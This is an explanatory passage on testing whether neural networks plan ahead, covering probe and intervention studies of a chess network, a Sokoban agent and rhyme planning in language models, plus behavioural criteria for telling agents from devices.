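For decoding, researchers often use a linear probe. If h is a list of activations, the probe gives each possible answer k a score

w_k · h + b_k,

where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant, both learned from examples. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. A probe might learn to work out the answer for itself, so researchers also train one on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and compare the results.

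Being able to decode a system's future outputs from its internal state is not enough to show that it plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the model does not need to plan to produce them. A network may also contain information that it never uses.

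The match in the last step matters because damaging a network often changes its behaviour. If researchers replace "left" with "right" in a supposed plan and the network then goes right, that is much stronger evidence that the network uses the plan than if it just performs worse.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used it without the engine's search through possible moves, so it processed each position once and gave each legal move a probability. They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

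Given the network's first move, a probe predicted with 92 per cent accuracy which square the same player would move to after the opponent's reply. A probe on a random network was 15 per cent accurate.

The researchers then made a small change to each puzzle that affected the best move, and copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. When they did this at the square of the player's move after next, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the square of the first move, the most sensitive one in each puzzle gave an average fall of only 0.55.

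They also found a connection that carried information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million of its type, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

The network's first move therefore depends on information about a later one. But these interventions mostly removed information, so they did not show that the network would follow a different plan if researchers inserted one. The puzzles were also unusually likely to require looking ahead. The experiment examined only one line of play in each puzzle, so it did not show that the network compares alternatives.

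*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though its look-ahead varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits learned in training can override this look-ahead, so a network can look ahead in a position without acting on the result.

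### Plans in a box-pushing network

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play from rewards alone. Its training was model-free, meaning that nobody gave it a model of the maze or a search procedure, but it could still have developed its own.

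For each square, their probes predicted whether the player would step there again and from which direction, and whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board alone. Over the whole board, the decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Some paths grew forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a blocked path. When the researchers made the player wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

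The researchers then tried to make the network follow a worse plan. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that led into it. The attempt counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size instead.

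| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | With random weights | Box takes the long route | With random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results with random weights varied widely between sets, but the probe's weights did better in every layer. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and the network completed the rest. In their examples, the decoded plan changed to the long route before the player had finished it. Both observations weigh against the objection a sceptic could raise, that the added weights act like a barrier and a signpost, which would also redirect a machine that only reacts.

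In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They found 59 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board, that store the future paths of the player and the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 points, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3, so the path channels' larger effect is not just due to their greater number.

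The network extends a path by passing activation from one square to the next in the direction of movement. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along the path and remove it. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Nobody designed this process, but it resembles the way the signal spreads through Toto's landmarks.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the earlier probes had picked up some channels that only correlated with the plan. Directly altering the channels for the player's path changed the next move as intended 53 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent using probes. For boxes, the figures were 86 and 83 per cent.

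This is strong evidence that the network represents possible paths and uses them to choose its moves. It is less clear how the network represents their value. It usually picks the shorter path because that path connects box and target first, not because it stores a lower value for longer paths, as we might expect from the small penalty for each step in training. The interventions also changed the routes but not the value of getting a box onto a target, so they did not test devaluation as the rat experiments did.

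### Rhymes in language models

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". Activations associated with "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

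When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before the rhyme changed too. They also inserted an unrelated word, "green" or "rabbit", at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended the new line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. These results closely match the three-step test. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

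Work on other models in 2026 has given mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen count a word as planned only if the model's representation of it causes the model to write that word later and shapes the earlier words to fit it. They tested this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, only models with at least 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, reliably chose "an". Suppressing the 14-billion-parameter model's activations for words like "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an".

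These models planned much less in couplets. In the larger ones, changing the rhyme at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. The words leading up to it also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the old words had. Some larger models seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", but seldom a whole line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues were more positive about planning in *What's the plan?* (2026). They changed both the rhyme and the words before it by altering activations at the end of the first line, and concluded that models with as few as a billion parameters plan implicitly.

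Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement. They tested 14 models from three families, and in many of them a probe could decode the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of its completions, depending on the layer. The replacement had almost no effect in the other 13 models.

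Most of those models did switch rhymes when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. They apparently used information from that word when they needed a rhyme, instead of storing a rhyme beforehand. Altering the activations at the last word is nearly the same as changing the word itself, so a change of rhyme there is weak evidence of a plan. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts for this experiment, so their percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very large. In several of the other models, including the largest from each of the other two families, a probe alone would have suggested a plan at a place where the model was not using one.

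### Judging from behaviour alone

Researchers cannot always look inside a system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way to decide from behaviour whether to describe it as a device, which responds to inputs by a rule, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. If D is the probability of the observed actions given the device descriptions, and A their probability given the agent descriptions, then

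probability of an agent = A/(A + D),

assuming that both kinds were equally likely beforehand.

One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumes that the triangle can respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move. The agent explanation assumes that it is trying to reach one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table gives −ln D and −ln A, so the lower number belongs to the better explanation.

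| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moved at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The agent description makes the actions on the direct path to the balloon about 940 times more probable than the device description does. But the result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. A homing cart would also go straight to a balloon in an open room, and this method would classify it as an agent because none of the allowed devices can sense a balloon from a distance. If the observer added such a device, the two descriptions might fit nearly equally well. Orseau and colleagues accept that the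 result is relative to the observer, and they treat the thermostat as a borderline case because its two descriptions are equally simple.

They also note that it can be natural to describe a system as an agent even if it only reacts. Their example is the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well even without the program's search. Saying that it "wants to win" is far shorter than listing its weights. But the chess network also suggests moves without an outside search, and it was found to look ahead internally. The lack of a separate search program therefore does not prove that a network only reacts.

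There is a more general problem with tests of behaviour. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list of sensible conversations. The same idea applies to planning:

1. Any finite test allows only a finite number of input sequences, if the tester can distinguish only finitely many inputs.
2. For each sequence, we can record what a planner would do next.
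3. A machine that looks up these records would behave exactly as the planner does throughout the test.
4. Therefore, no finite test of behaviour can prove that a machine plans.

The argument is sound, but the table grows quickly. With four possible inputs at each of 20 steps, it needs about 1.5 trillion entries. With ten possible inputs at each of 100 steps, it needs more than 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a small machine passes a long and varied test, we can therefore rule out a complete table, but not a compact set of rules that happens to suit the test. For this reason, it helps if the test includes situations unlike those in which the machine learned.

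Inspecting a machine's internals gives better evidence. If a door closes, someone has to correct every entry in a reactive machine's table whose route goes through that door, whereas a planner needs only one change to its model. The Sokoban network behaves more like the planner in this respect. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend its paths by 1.4, it solved a maze 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on mazes 10 squares wide.
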